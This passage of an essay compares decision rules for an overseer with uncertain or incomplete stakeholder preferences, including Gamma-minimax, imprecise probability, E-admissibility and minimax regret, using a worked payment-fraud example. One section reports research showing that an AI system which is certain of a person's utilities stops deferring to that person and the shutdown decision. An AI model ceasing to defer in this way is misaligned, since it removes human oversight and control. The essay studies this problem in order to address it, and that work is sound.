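If the overseer cannot learn any more and must act, they need a further rule for choosing among the nondominated actions. The best known is Gamma-minimax. The overseer finds each action's highest expected loss across the class of priors, then picks the action for which this loss is lowest. Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, places the rule between ordinary Bayesian analysis, which it matches when the class contains only one prior, and pure worst-case reasoning, which it matches when the class contains every prior.

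In the payment run, a clean run sent on time has a loss of 0, holding has a loss of 1, and releasing has an expected loss of p(2 + 8w). The expected loss from releasing is at most 8.4p, so the overseer should hold when p is above 1/8.4, or 0.119, which is the lowest threshold in the class.

Posterior regret Gamma-minimax works like minimax regret, except that the overseer measures each action's shortfall, or regret, under every prior in the class instead of under every hypothesis. At p = 0.20, the largest regret is 0.68 for releasing and 0.28 for holding, so the overseer should hold. In general, the largest regret is 8.4p − 1 for releasing and 1 − 3.6p for holding. These are equal at p = 1/6, so the threshold is about 0.167.

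Researchers disagree about which rule to use, partly because the worst-case loss rule depends on where the scale has its zero. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) criticizes that rule because a constant term in the loss can change its choice, but not the choice under a regret rule. For example, setting the zero at a released fraud under each hypothesis adds 10 to every utility under the cautious hypothesis and 2 to every utility under the even hypothesis, and leaves B and H unchanged. Holding is then worth 9 or 1, and releasing a clean run is worth 10 or 2, so both actions have their lowest expected utility at w = 0.2.

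| Rule | t with zero at a clean run sent on time | t with zero at a released fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-minimax | 0.119 | 0.278 |
| Posterior regret Gamma-minimax | 0.167 | 0.167 |

At p = 0.20, whether Gamma-minimax recommends a hold therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. One could defend some zeros as more natural than others, for example if a clean run is equally good for stakeholders of either kind, but that requires comparing how well off people are under different preferences. Averaging only requires comparing their gains and losses. This seems to me a good reason to prefer the regret version when preferences are uncertain.

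Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions*, object to both rules. In their example, three priors lead to three beliefs about an unknown number, with means of 0, 1 and 0.5 and variances of 10, 0.1 and 5, and the loss is the square of the error. Gamma-minimax gives an estimate of 0, the mean of the belief with the largest variance, because that belief has the largest expected losses. If the second belief is right, this estimate has an expected loss of 1.1 instead of the minimum of 0.1, an increase of 1,000%. The regret version gives 0.5, with an increase of up to 250%. They propose minimising the largest percentage increase instead, which gives an estimate of 10/11 and an increase of at most about 8%.

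This proposal looks better when losses are compared in percentages than in absolute terms. The estimate of 10/11 can add as much as 0.83 to the expected loss, while the regret estimate adds at most 0.25. Percentages also depend on where the scale's zero is set, though not on its unit. If a clean run sent on time counts as zero, the proposal gives the payment run a threshold of 0.182, close to the regret rule's 0.167.

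Using any of these rules amounts to choosing a precise weight, which the overseer was trying to avoid. With the original zero, Gamma-minimax gives the same threshold as averaging with a weight of 0.8 on the cautious hypothesis. The regret version gives the same threshold as averaging with a weight of 0.5, the midpoint of the range, because the gain from holding is linear in w. Under the regret version, an overseer who chose a range of 0.2 to 0.9 would in effect be using 0.55.

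### Updating first and deciding afterwards

Suppose the overseer can survey the suppliers before deciding, and the survey identifies the right hypothesis 70% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. With a single prior, the overseer does equally well by planning a response to each possible result in advance or by waiting for the result, updating the prior and then choosing. Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, shows that with a class of priors, updating every prior and then minimising the worst expected loss can lead to a worse overall plan than choosing the plan in advance.

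Augustin assumes a single loss function, but the result still holds if we treat each preference hypothesis as a state of the world. We measure losses relative to the best action under each hypothesis. At p = 0.20, releasing has a loss of 1.0 if the stakeholders are cautious, and holding has a loss of 0.6 if they are even.

If the survey favours the even hypothesis, the range of weights on the cautious hypothesis shifts from 0.2–0.8 to 0.10–0.63. The worst expected loss is then 0.63 for releasing and 0.54 for holding, so the overseer holds. The overseer also holds if the survey favours the cautious hypothesis, so the survey never changes the decision. Yet before the result is known, the worst expected loss is 0.48 for always holding and 0.28 for following the survey.

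Updating first does badly here because it ignores how probable the survey result was under each prior. Releasing after an "even" result looks worst if the original weight was 0.8, but the probability of that result is only 38% at that weight, compared with 62% at a weight of 0.2. In Augustin's more extreme example, the class contains every possible prior, so updating leaves it as wide as before and an overseer who updates first learns nothing from the data.

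Planning in advance also has a drawback, because the plan requires a release after the "even" result, although holding then has the lower worst expected loss. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) compares this to a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that meets it.

Augustin thinks there are sound arguments on both sides, and Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, still finds little consensus. Lim treats planning in advance as the benchmark, because deciding after seeing the data can amount to using beliefs outside the original class. Lim would allow deciding afterward only when the class expresses doubt about possibilities that the data cannot tell apart, separately for each group of such possibilities. The survey does not meet this condition, since it is meant to tell the hypotheses apart. An overseer who can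 commit to a plan before running the survey therefore has good reason to do so.

### How wide the class should be

The hold at p = 0.35 was robust for weights between 0.2 and 0.8. If the overseer had chosen a range of 0.1 to 0.9 instead, the thresholds would run from 0.357 to 0.109 and the hold would not be robust. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, even the hold at p = 0.20 would be robust. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these ranges.

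Existing guidance on the choice is limited. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) reports four criteria from Berger, including that a class should be easy to elicit and "big enough to reflect prior uncertainty". The second of these restates the question of how big the class should be. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) calls defining the nature and size of the class "the challenge". It also quotes Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, who recommended checking what happens in "a reasonable neighbourhood" of one's initial opinion, though this advice doesn't specify what counts as reasonable.

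In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) consider all priors within a certain distance of a main one. They suggest setting that distance by asking for a range of plausible means for some familiar quantity, which makes the choice easier to discuss. This method suits the payment run, where H is fixed and only the mean of B matters. Weights from 0.2 to 0.8 correspond to a mean B between 2.6 and 7.4, and someone who knows the suppliers may be able to say whether that range is too narrow. But an overseer who could not justify 50–50 over 35–65 must now justify both ends of the range.

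A partial answer is to start from the decision and work backwards. At p = 0.20, the overseer can report, without choosing a class, that holding is right if the cautious hypothesis has a weight above 0.375. At p = 0.35, that threshold falls to about 0.11. Stakeholders who find 0.11 implausibly low can accept the hold without agreeing on a more precise weight. Many of them might reasonably disagree about whether the weight exceeds 0.375, and the overseer will then need either better information about their preferences or a reason for choosing a particular weight.

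## Imprecise probability: leaving some cases undecided

A robust Bayesian overseer works with a range of weights because nobody can say which one is right. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and other defenders of imprecise probability think there may be no right weight to find. In their view, someone with little evidence should hold a set of probabilities as their considered opinion, not as a stopgap until they discover the correct number. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane have extended the approach to sets that also contain utilities.

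Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, explains the appeal of this view before arguing against it. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence gives no reason to put the chance that the next item is more toothpaste at 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and a cleverer person with the same evidence could do no better. A range such as 10% to 80% seems a more honest answer. Levi wrote that in some situations "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

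The overseer of the payment run knows similarly little about what a fraud would mean to the suppliers. Under this approach, the overseer keeps both hypotheses without weighting them. The result is a preference set, which contains every preference hypothesis the overseer has not ruled out.

If the suppliers have no exact trade-off, questioning them further will never narrow the set to a single pair of values for B and H.

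### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the axiom that a person can rank any two options or judge them equally good. According to Hill (2018), theorists who weaken it appeal to both psychological realism and normative considerations.

A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference. Suppliers who cannot rank holding the run against releasing it at p = 0.20 may seem indifferent, but if they were, any small improvement to the hold would make them prefer it. If a slightly shorter delay costs 0.9 instead of 1, holding still gains 1.1 under the cautious hypothesis and loses 0.5 under the even one. They therefore still cannot rank holding against releasing, even though the shorter hold is better than the longer one.

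A group may be unable to rank two options even when each of its members can, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) point out in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. Suppose the owners are cautious and the suppliers have even preferences. At p = 0.20, each can rank the two actions, but they disagree, so the group cannot rank them if it requires every member to agree.

Conversely, a group's preferences can be complete even when every member's have gaps, provided that somebody selects one utility function for each member and a weight for each function. An overseer who averages when the stakeholders have no settled trade-off does much the same, filling gaps that they left open.

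### Representing gaps with many utilities

Shapley and Baucells in 1998, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, showed what remains of expected utility theory without completeness. Danan and colleagues state the result for lotteries with known probabilities. They keep transitivity and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself. They also keep independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged, and a slightly stronger version of continuity. A person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

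L is at least as good as M exactly when E_u(L) ≥ E_u(M) for every u in U,

where E_u(L) is the expected utility of lottery L according to the function u. If the person can also rank every pair of lotteries, a single function is enough, and the result is ordinary expected utility theory.

The set in the theorem is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. A set that contains the cautious and even hypotheses therefore also contains every hypothesis with H = 1 and B between 1 and 9. Adding these doesn't change any rankings, because an action that is better at both ends of the range is better everywhere in between.

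*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) extends the theory to people whose beliefs, as well as tastes, are incomplete. Such a person has a set of probabilities and a set of utilities, and prefers one action to another only when it has higher expected utility under every admissible combination of the two.

### The undecided band

Holding the run is better under every hypothesis when p is above the highest threshold in the set, and releasing it is better under every hypothesis when p is below the lowest. The undecided band is the range between these two thresholds, where holding is better under some hypotheses and releasing is better under others.

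In the running example, the band extends from 0.10 to 0.50. At p = 0.55, holding gains 4.5 under the cautious hypothesis and 0.1 under the even one, so the overseer should hold. At p = 0.05, holding loses 0.5 under the cautious hypothesis and 0.9 under the even one, so the overseer should release. At p = 0.20, holding gains under the cautious hypothesis but loses under the even one, so the theory leaves the choice undecided.

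The overseer can find the band without a common scale, and so without knowing whether a day's delay matters as much to a cautious stakeholder as to one with even preferences. If we multiply all the cautious utilities by 1,000, the cautious threshold is still 0.10 and the band is unchanged, but averaging with equal weights would now give a threshold of about 0.10 instead of 0.17.

The drawback is that the band ignores how much is at stake. At p = 0.49, holding gains 3.90 under the cautious hypothesis and loses only 0.02 under the even one, yet the case is undecided. A far-fetched hypothesis also counts as much as any other once it is in the set. If the overseer cannot rule out that a fraud would bankrupt the suppliers, with B = 1,000, the lower end of the band falls from 0.10 to 0.001, and almost no run is safe to release.

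An imprecise forecast widens the band of undecided cases. If the chance of fraud could be anywhere within a range, whichever hypothesis is true, the overseer should hold only when the whole range is above 0.50 and release only when the whole range is below 0.10. A forecast of 0.45 to 0.65 leaves the case undecided, although its midpoint of 0.55 would justify a hold. With a margin of 0.05 on either side, cases with midpoints from 0.05 to 0.55 are undecided.

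Suppose again that cautious companies guard their payments better, so their chance of fraud is 0.08, compared with 0.30 for companies with even preferences. Holding the run then loses 0.20 if the company is cautious and 0.40 if its preferences are even, so the overseer should release it in either case. An overseer who overlooked the link between caution and fraud risk would also consider a cautious company with a 0.30 chance of fraud, for which holding gains 2.0, and would call the case undecided.

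For this reason it can be better to describe incomplete preferences with a set of pairs, each made up of a probability and a utility function. Such sets are typically not convex, according to Nau (2006) in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. This matters because averaging the figures for the two kinds of company gives a 0.19 chance of fraud and a B of 5, for which holding gains 0.14, even though releasing is better for both real kinds. An overseer who filled in the set with such averages would create a disagreement that did not exist.

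### Choosing among more than two actions

With more than two actions, the overseer needs an exact rule for which ones to keep. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) compare several in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*. An action is maximal if no single alternative has a higher expected utility under every member of the set. It is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for it, under at least one member. Maximal and E-admissible actions correspond closely to Insua's nondominated and potentially optimal actions, respectively. Kikuti and colleagues state the rules for sets of probabilities with one utility function, but they work the same way when the utilities vary.

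For two actions, the rules always agree. If holding is not better than releasing under every hypothesis, then releasing is at least as good under some hypothesis, which makes it both maximal and E-admissible. A third action can separate them. In this example, the overseer can also slow a process down, and the numbers are expected utilities:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 10 | 0 |
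| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Slow down | 4 | 4 |

Slowing down is maximal because neither alternative beats it under both hypotheses. It does better than waiting under hypothesis 1 and better than intervening under hypothesis 2. But it is not E-admissible, because it is never the best of the three, even when the hypotheses are averaged. If hypothesis 1 has weight w, intervening is worth 10w and waiting is worth 10(1 − w). The larger of these is always at least 5, which is more than slowing down is worth.

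Levi's theory requires E-admissibility, so it excludes slowing down. If coin tosses are an option, slowing down is not even maximal, because tossing a coin between intervening and waiting has an expected utility of 5 under both hypotheses, while slowing down has only 4. A cautious overseer might still prefer to slow down because it guarantees 4, while intervening or waiting could yield 0. Expected utility doesn't justify that preference, so the overseer would need another reason, such as the difficulty of defending a coin toss to the stakeholders afterwards.

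If slowing down were worth 6 under both hypotheses, it would be the best action for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. It would be E-admissible if the preference set included averages of the two hypotheses, but not if it contained only the original two. An overseer with three or more options therefore has to decide whether stakeholders could plausibly have intermediate preferences.

Kikuti and colleagues also describe a weaker rule, interval dominance, which excludes an action only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. This rule can fail to exclude an action that is worse under every hypothesis. At p = 0.60, holding the payment run is better than releasing it under both hypotheses. If a released fraud counts as zero, holding is worth 9 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, while releasing is worth 4 and 0.8 respectively. These ranges overlap,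 so interval dominance excludes neither action.

### Forced choices and apparent irrationality

Questionnaires rarely let people answer that they cannot compare two options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this makes rational people look irrational to anyone who tries to learn their preferences from their answers.

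They study an AI system that assists a person whose utilities it must learn. The system can take a new action, keep things as they are, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the system off. If the person chooses without error and the system is uncertain about their utilities, deferring is always optimal because the person will pick the better outcome. If the person makes random errors and the system is certain of their utilities, deferring is never optimal because the system expects to choose better than the person.

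Benavoli and colleagues then consider a rational person with two utility functions who has to choose between options that they cannot compare. They assume that the person combines the two functions using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next, around an average of m. If an option gains d₁ according to one function and d₂ according to the other, the probability that the person chooses it is approximately

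Φ( (m·d₁ + (1 − m)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ = √(m(1 − m)/s).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a larger s means the stakeholder keeps more steadily to the average weight. In the payment run at p = 0.20, the gain from holding is 1.0 under the cautious function and −0.6 under the even one. With m = 0.5 and s = 20, a stakeholder who has both functions would choose to hold about 87% of the time and to release about 13%. At p = 0.60, holding has a positive gain under both functions, so the stakeholder would always choose to hold.

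A learner who assumes that everyone has a single utility function will treat the 13% as errors. If the learner is also certain of that function, it will stop deferring to a person who has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and prove that no alternative then dominates deferring to a rational person. They make the same criticism of language model training, where developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them answer "I can't compare them".

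The argument is strongest as a criticism of how researchers collect preferences. The conclusion that the system stops deferring requires a learner with no uncertainty, and a less confident learner might still defer to someone whose answers vary. The proposed remedy also doesn't guarantee the best option, only one that no other option dominates. When the person's two functions conflict, the system may be unable to rank any action first.

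Still, the formula suggests that an overseer could learn why stakeholders contradict themselves by checking at which probabilities of fraud they do so. Careless stakeholders would sometimes contradict themselves at any probability, whereas stakeholders with a gap in their preferences would do so only inside the undecided band. People also contradict themselves when two options are almost equally good, but those contradictions should cluster around a single threshold instead of spreading across the band.

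A learner can recover more than one utility function from suitable data. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who made 100 choices among 60 options and could select several options at once. Their model recovered both functions, except for changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

### No advice where it is most needed

An obvious objection is that the theory leaves undecided the cases where an overseer would want advice. Few people need help with a run that has a 1% or a 90% chance of fraud. In the running example, the band covers two fifths of all possible probabilities, including the 0.20 that the overseer faces. The overseer also can't postpone the choice, because doing nothing releases the payments.

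Defenders can answer that the advice averaging gives at p = 0.20 depends on the weights. Averaging recommends a hold if the cautious hypothesis has a weight above 0.375 and a release otherwise, so an overseer with no basis for choosing a weight has no basis for the advice. Finding that a case is undecided is also useful, because the overseer learns that the disagreement is about values and that a slightly better forecast will probably not resolve it. When there are many options, the theory can still exclude some of them.

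This is a good defence of the band as a description of what the overseer knows, but it does not make the theory a complete guide to action. Levi accepted this, since his decision rule has a second step. As Elga describes the rule, an action must first maximise expected utility under at least one probability function in the set, then meet further conditions that depend on the person's value judgements.

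### Reasonable choices that are worse together

Elga raises a different problem, about sequences of choices. Imagine someone whose probability for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. They care only about money, and they know that they will receive offers of two bets, one straight after the other:

| Bet | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Both figures are inside the person's range, so permissive rules such as Levi's and Walley's allow them to reject either bet. But a person who rejects both misses the guaranteed $5 they would get by accepting both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

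The same problem arises with imprecise preferences. Suppose the overseer handles two runs for the same stakeholders, alike except that one has a 0.20 chance of fraud and the other 0.15. Both are in the undecided band, so the overseer may release the riskier run and hold the safer one. Holding the riskier run and releasing the safer one would have been better by 0.5 under the cautious hypothesis and by 0.1 under the even one. The difference is the stakes multiplied by the gap between the probabilities, or (B + H) × 0.05. This is positive for every hypothesis in the set.

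One response is to accept the result. Elga quotes Levi as denying that people must use the same probabilities in two separate decisions, and cites Levi's complaint that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity". Seidenfeld wrote that people who refuse both sides of a bet may be cowards, but that "cowards may be rational". An overseer who acts for other people would find this response hard to accept, because the stakeholders bear a loss that the overseer could have foreseen under every account of what they value.

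Elga also considers rules that would prevent the loss. A person who used the midpoint of the range, 45%, would accept both bets. But $45 would then have to be their exact price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, which is odd when the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability. Under another rule, choosing narrows the range, so someone who rejects bet A would afterwards put the chance of rain between 60% and 80% and would therefore accept bet B. Elga objects that choosing a bet should not change anyone's view of the weather, just as wearing a raincoat should not make anyone more confident that it will rain.

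That objection seems weaker for preferences than for beliefs. A supplier who has never weighed delay against fraud may settle the question by choosing, and could reasonably let that choice guide later ones. But the overseer's decision to hold a run is not evidence of what the suppliers value, so it gives the overseer no reason to narrow the set.

A decision maker can also judge whole plans instead of single choices. Rejecting both bets is a bad plan because accepting both is better whatever the weather. Kikuti and colleagues note that under maximality and E-admissibility, a person who works backwards from the last decision, keeping only acceptable options at each stage, ends up with the same plans as someone who compares complete plans at the start. Under the worst-case rule or interval dominance, a person who works backwards can discard a later step that belongs to a plan they would have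 accepted at the start.

Elga replies that having made a plan earlier gives a person no reason to follow it now. A person who has rejected bet A and now faces bet B has the same possible gains and losses as someone never offered bet A, so if both care only about money, rationality cannot require them to choose differently. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a reply in *Erkenntnis*, separates the principle Elga defends about sequences of choices from the claim that only precise probabilities can satisfy it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

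The assumption that past choices do not matter is doubtful for an overseer, because stakeholders can compare how it treated two runs and demand an explanation if it held the safer one and released the riskier one. The overseer can avoid this by fixing a cut-off within the band, such as 0.30, and applying it to every similar run.

This answer concedes something to Elga, because an overseer with a cut-off of 0.30 behaves exactly like one who averages with a weight of 1/6 on the cautious hypothesis. But the overseer need not believe that 1/6 is the right weight, just as a speed limit of 30 can be useful even if 29 or 31 would have served as well. The overseer needs some cut-off to be consistent, but any point in the band would meet that requirement.

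### Acting inside the band

The simplest way to act inside the band is to have a default. An overseer who releases every undecided run has in effect adopted the even threshold of 0.50, and one who holds every undecided run has adopted the cautious threshold of 0.10. Either default is consistent from case to case, and neither requires a common scale. But each can be costly if the hypothesis it disregards is the right one:

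| p | Cost of releasing if stakeholders are cautious | Cost of holding if their preferences are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.49 | 3.90 | 0.02 |

Near the top of the band, an overseer who releases by default risks a large loss to avoid a tiny one. Holding by default has a similar fault near the bottom, though the losses are smaller. A default is easiest to defend when there is an independent reason for it, for example if the suppliers have a contractual right to prompt payment and the overseer needs a strong case to override it.

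The overseer could instead refer undecided cases to the stakeholders, which provides more information but delays the decision. Referral works best when the stakeholders know their own trade-off. If they don't, asking them still lets the people who will bear the consequences make the choice, but it won't reveal a hidden threshold. Referral can also be a poor option. If an answer takes a day to arrive, referring the run delays the payments just as a hold would. A wide band will also produce many referrals, and Benavoli and colleagues expect a system that learns several utility functions to defer more often than one that learns a single function.

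A third approach is to apply a second criterion to the remaining options. According to research cited by Benavoli and colleagues, much human behaviour fits this pattern, in which people first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then choose among them on other grounds, often with some randomness. An overseer should leave out the randomness, because it could lead them to hold the safer of two runs and release the riskier one.

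The result can depend on which options survive the first step. For example, the second criterion might be to choose the action with the best worst case. An overseer who keeps every maximal action will then slow the process down, because that guarantees 4. An overseer who keeps only E-admissible actions has already excluded slowing down, and intervening and waiting tie under the criterion because each has a worst case of 0.

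## Minimax regret and other worst-case rules

At p = 0.20, releasing the payment run falls 1.0 short of the best choice in expected utility if the stakeholders are cautious, and holding it falls 0.6 short if their preferences are even. An overseer who follows minimax regret holds the run because holding has the smaller worst-case shortfall. The overseer can also tell the stakeholders that this shortfall in expected utility is at most 0.6, whichever hypothesis is true.

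The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule around 1950 for people who could not assign probabilities to possible states of the world. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, apply it to software that recommends products to customers whose tastes it knows only roughly. If U is the set of utility functions the customer might have, the largest regret of option x is

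MR(x) = max over u in U of [max over x′ of u(x′) − u(x)].

A product's largest regret is the loss the customer would suffer if an adversary could see the recommendation and then choose the customer's tastes from U. In one example, five products have largest regrets of 7, 10, 15, 15 and 18. The software recommends the first, which guarantees a loss of at most 7 for any tastes in U. Regret here means how much the customer could lose because their tastes are uncertain, not how they feel about the choice.

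### Half the weight on each extreme

The largest regret from releasing the run is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, which occurs if the stakeholders are cautious. The largest regret from holding it is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, which occurs if their preferences are even. The two are equal at p = 1/6, so that is the threshold. Averaging with equal weights gives the same threshold.

When the hypotheses conflict, minimax regret gives the same decision as averaging the two extreme hypotheses with half the weight on each. The largest regret from releasing is the highest gain from holding under any hypothesis in the set, and the largest regret from holding is the lowest gain with its sign reversed. Holding therefore has the smaller maximum regret when the highest and lowest gains add up to more than zero, which is also when their average is positive.

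Only the smallest and largest values of B affect the threshold, which is 1/6 whether the set contains just B = 1 and B = 9 or every value in between as well. Each extreme gets half the weight even if it is far-fetched, so if the overseer could not rule out B = 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.002.

Suppose the overseer learns that 90% of similar companies have even preferences and 10% are cautious. Averaging now gives a threshold of 0.36, so the overseer releases the run at p = 0.20. An overseer who kept to minimax regret would still hold the run, which is worse than releasing it by 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.44 on average. Minimax regret is meant for cases where the overseer has no such percentages, and it is hard to defend when they are available.

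Within the undecided band, the rule does better in the worst case than a fixed default. Holding every run can lose up to 0.8 in expected utility per run, and releasing every run can lose up to 4, while a threshold of 1/6 limits the loss to 0.67. To apply the rule, the overseer has to compare losses under different hypotheses, so minimax regret needs a common scale, which finding the band did not.

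### The case for a guarantee

Savage could not give what Boutilier and colleagues call a "categorical" defence of minimax regret. Bayesians object that a person who lacks probabilities can always form some, and many regard the rule as too cautious.

Boutilier and colleagues reply, mostly on practical grounds, that it is hard to construct a reasonable probability distribution over the utility functions of a wide range of people, and that calculations with one usually need approximations. Limits such as "B is between 1 and 9" are easier to obtain and update. The largest regret is also an upper limit on the average loss under any distribution over the set. For a hold at p = 0.20, the average loss is 0.6 multiplied by the probability of even preferences, so it cannot exceed 0.6.

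They also argue that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turns out badly. They cite experience in procurement, where clients of automated systems did not want to "leave money on the table" even if this was unlikely. These clients wanted a firm limit on how much they might have saved by answering more questions.

The procurement clients have a good reason to ask for a limit on regret, but that doesn't mean the overseer should choose the action with the lowest limit. The overseer can calculate the largest regret of any action, including the one that averaging recommends. With 90% of the weight on even preferences, the overseer could release the run and report that the stakeholders' regret might be as high as 1.0. Some stakeholders would accept that risk for a better average result.

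The limit also covers only uncertainty about values. Four out of five runs with a 0.20 chance of fraud are clean, and holding a clean run delays the stakeholders by a full day, a loss of 1.0, under either hypothesis.

A different argument applies when the hypotheses describe people who disagree. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) notes that preferences can be ambiguous because stakeholders cannot reach a consensus. If the owners are cautious and the suppliers have even preferences, there is no single true hypothesis to assign a probability to. Minimax regret then keeps the largest loss to either group as small as possible, which has some appeal as a standard of fairness. However, it ignores the size of each group, so it would give the same answer for one owner and fifty suppliers as for fifty owners and one supplier.

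### Questions that shrink the largest regret

If the largest regret is too high, the overseer can ask the stakeholders a question, remove the hypotheses that conflict with the answer, and recalculate. The overseer repeats this until the largest regret falls below an acceptable level. The usual question is a standard gamble, a method also used to measure utilities, in which stakeholders choose between a certain outcome and a lottery.

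For the payment run, the overseer might ask whether a stakeholder would rather delay the run by a day than release it with a 20% chance of fraud. A "yes" means the stakeholder's threshold is below 0.20, and a "no" means it is above. At p = 0.20, either answer settles the decision and brings the largest regret to zero. Asking about a 30% chance of fraud instead would split the range from 0.10 to 0.50 evenly, but a "yes" would leave the decision open.

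Choosing which question to ask is harder when there are many options and outcomes. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, tested three ways of choosing the question on simulated bidders. In the smaller of two auction problems, the software bid low, medium or high for each of three goods, so there were 27 possible decisions and eight possible sets of goods won. There were 40 simulated bidders, and regret was measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

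One method used a worst-case rule to choose questions, picking the one whose less helpful answer would reduce the largest regret most. It always stalled after at most five questions, with the average guarantee still at 0.8, because by then every question had at least one answer that would not reduce the largest regret. Another method took a plain average of the reductions from the two answers. It lowered the guarantee only to 0.18 after 40 questions, and it sometimes got stuck on questions whose helpful answer was impossible.

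The best method weighted each answer by its probability, assuming all utility functions were equally likely. The average guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The bidders' actual losses were smaller than the guarantees. They were below 0.1 after five questions and almost zero after 20.

Probabilities were therefore reintroduced, but only to choose which questions to ask. If the probabilities are wrong, the software may need to ask more questions, but the guarantee still holds. In a test on flight bookings, Wang and Boutilier gave the software a rough distribution of travellers' tastes, and it found the best flight within four questions every time.

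Boutilier and colleagues later tried much larger problems, with 45 simulated users for each. The regrets below are averages, given as a percentage of the best option's value.

| Problem | Possible options | Largest regret at the start | Largest regret after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a car | 62 billion | 18% | Under 2% after 80, almost zero after 160 |
| Buying a house | 48 million | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 |

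In their most successful method, the software asks only about features of two options, the current recommendation and the alternative that could beat it by the most. Asking about whichever utility was least certain worked poorly on the car problem, because many of the questions concerned cars that the constraints ruled out. But the software can calculate in advance the maximum number of questions this slower method would need. With n unknown utilities, it takes at most about n log₂(m/ε) questions to bring the largest regret down to ε, where m is the initial uncertainty about an option's total utility.

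In *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization*, Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues (2020) choose the questions and the final recommendation together, using either minimax regret or worst-case utility. Their main application is housing in Los Angeles County, which had an estimated 58,000 homeless people and about 22,000 housing resources. In the software, policymakers compare allocation policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation. The researchers used real records of homeless people but simulated the policymakers' answers.

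*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. After a "yes" to the question about a 20% chance of fraud, B could still be anywhere from 4 to 9. If the next run has a 15% chance of fraud, the best action again depends on B. Holding has the smaller maximum regret, but that maximum is still 0.25. An overseer who will face many different runs may do better to measure the threshold itself than to ask only the questions needed for the current decision.

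All these question counts come from simulated people who never make mistakes. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that one true utility function exists and that nobody errs in giving or recording an answer. Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so their software cannot detect a mistake. If a cautious stakeholder accidentally answered "no" at 20%, the overseer would release the run and report a largest regret of zero, when the true regret was 1.0. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that such tools need user studies and better ways to handle errors.

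Real people may also be unwilling to answer 80 or 160 questions. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) warn in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* that too many questions tire people and can make their answers less reliable.

### Worst-case utility

An overseer can also apply worst-case reasoning without calculating regret, by choosing the action whose lowest expected utility across the preference set is highest. This is Gamma-minimax with no limits on the weights. Armbruster and Delage developed the idea in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, and it is now the basis of preference robust optimization. They consider every utility function that fits what is known about a person, such as choices the person has made between lotteries or a general dislike of risk.

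As with Gamma-minimax, the result for the payment run depends on which outcome is scored as zero. If that outcome is a clean run sent on time, holding is worth −1 and releasing is worth −10p in the worst case, so the overseer should hold when p is above 0.10.

Suppose the overseer instead measures gains over doing nothing, so releasing counts as zero. Holding then gains 10p − 1 under the cautious hypothesis and 2p − 1 under the even one. The worst case is 2p − 1, so the overseer should hold only when p is above 0.50.

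Both calculations use the same values of B and H, but their thresholds are at opposite ends of the undecided band, so one holds every undecided run and the other releases them all. These outcomes match the two defaults. An overseer who says only that the decision was "robust to the worst case" has not told the stakeholders which outcome they are getting.

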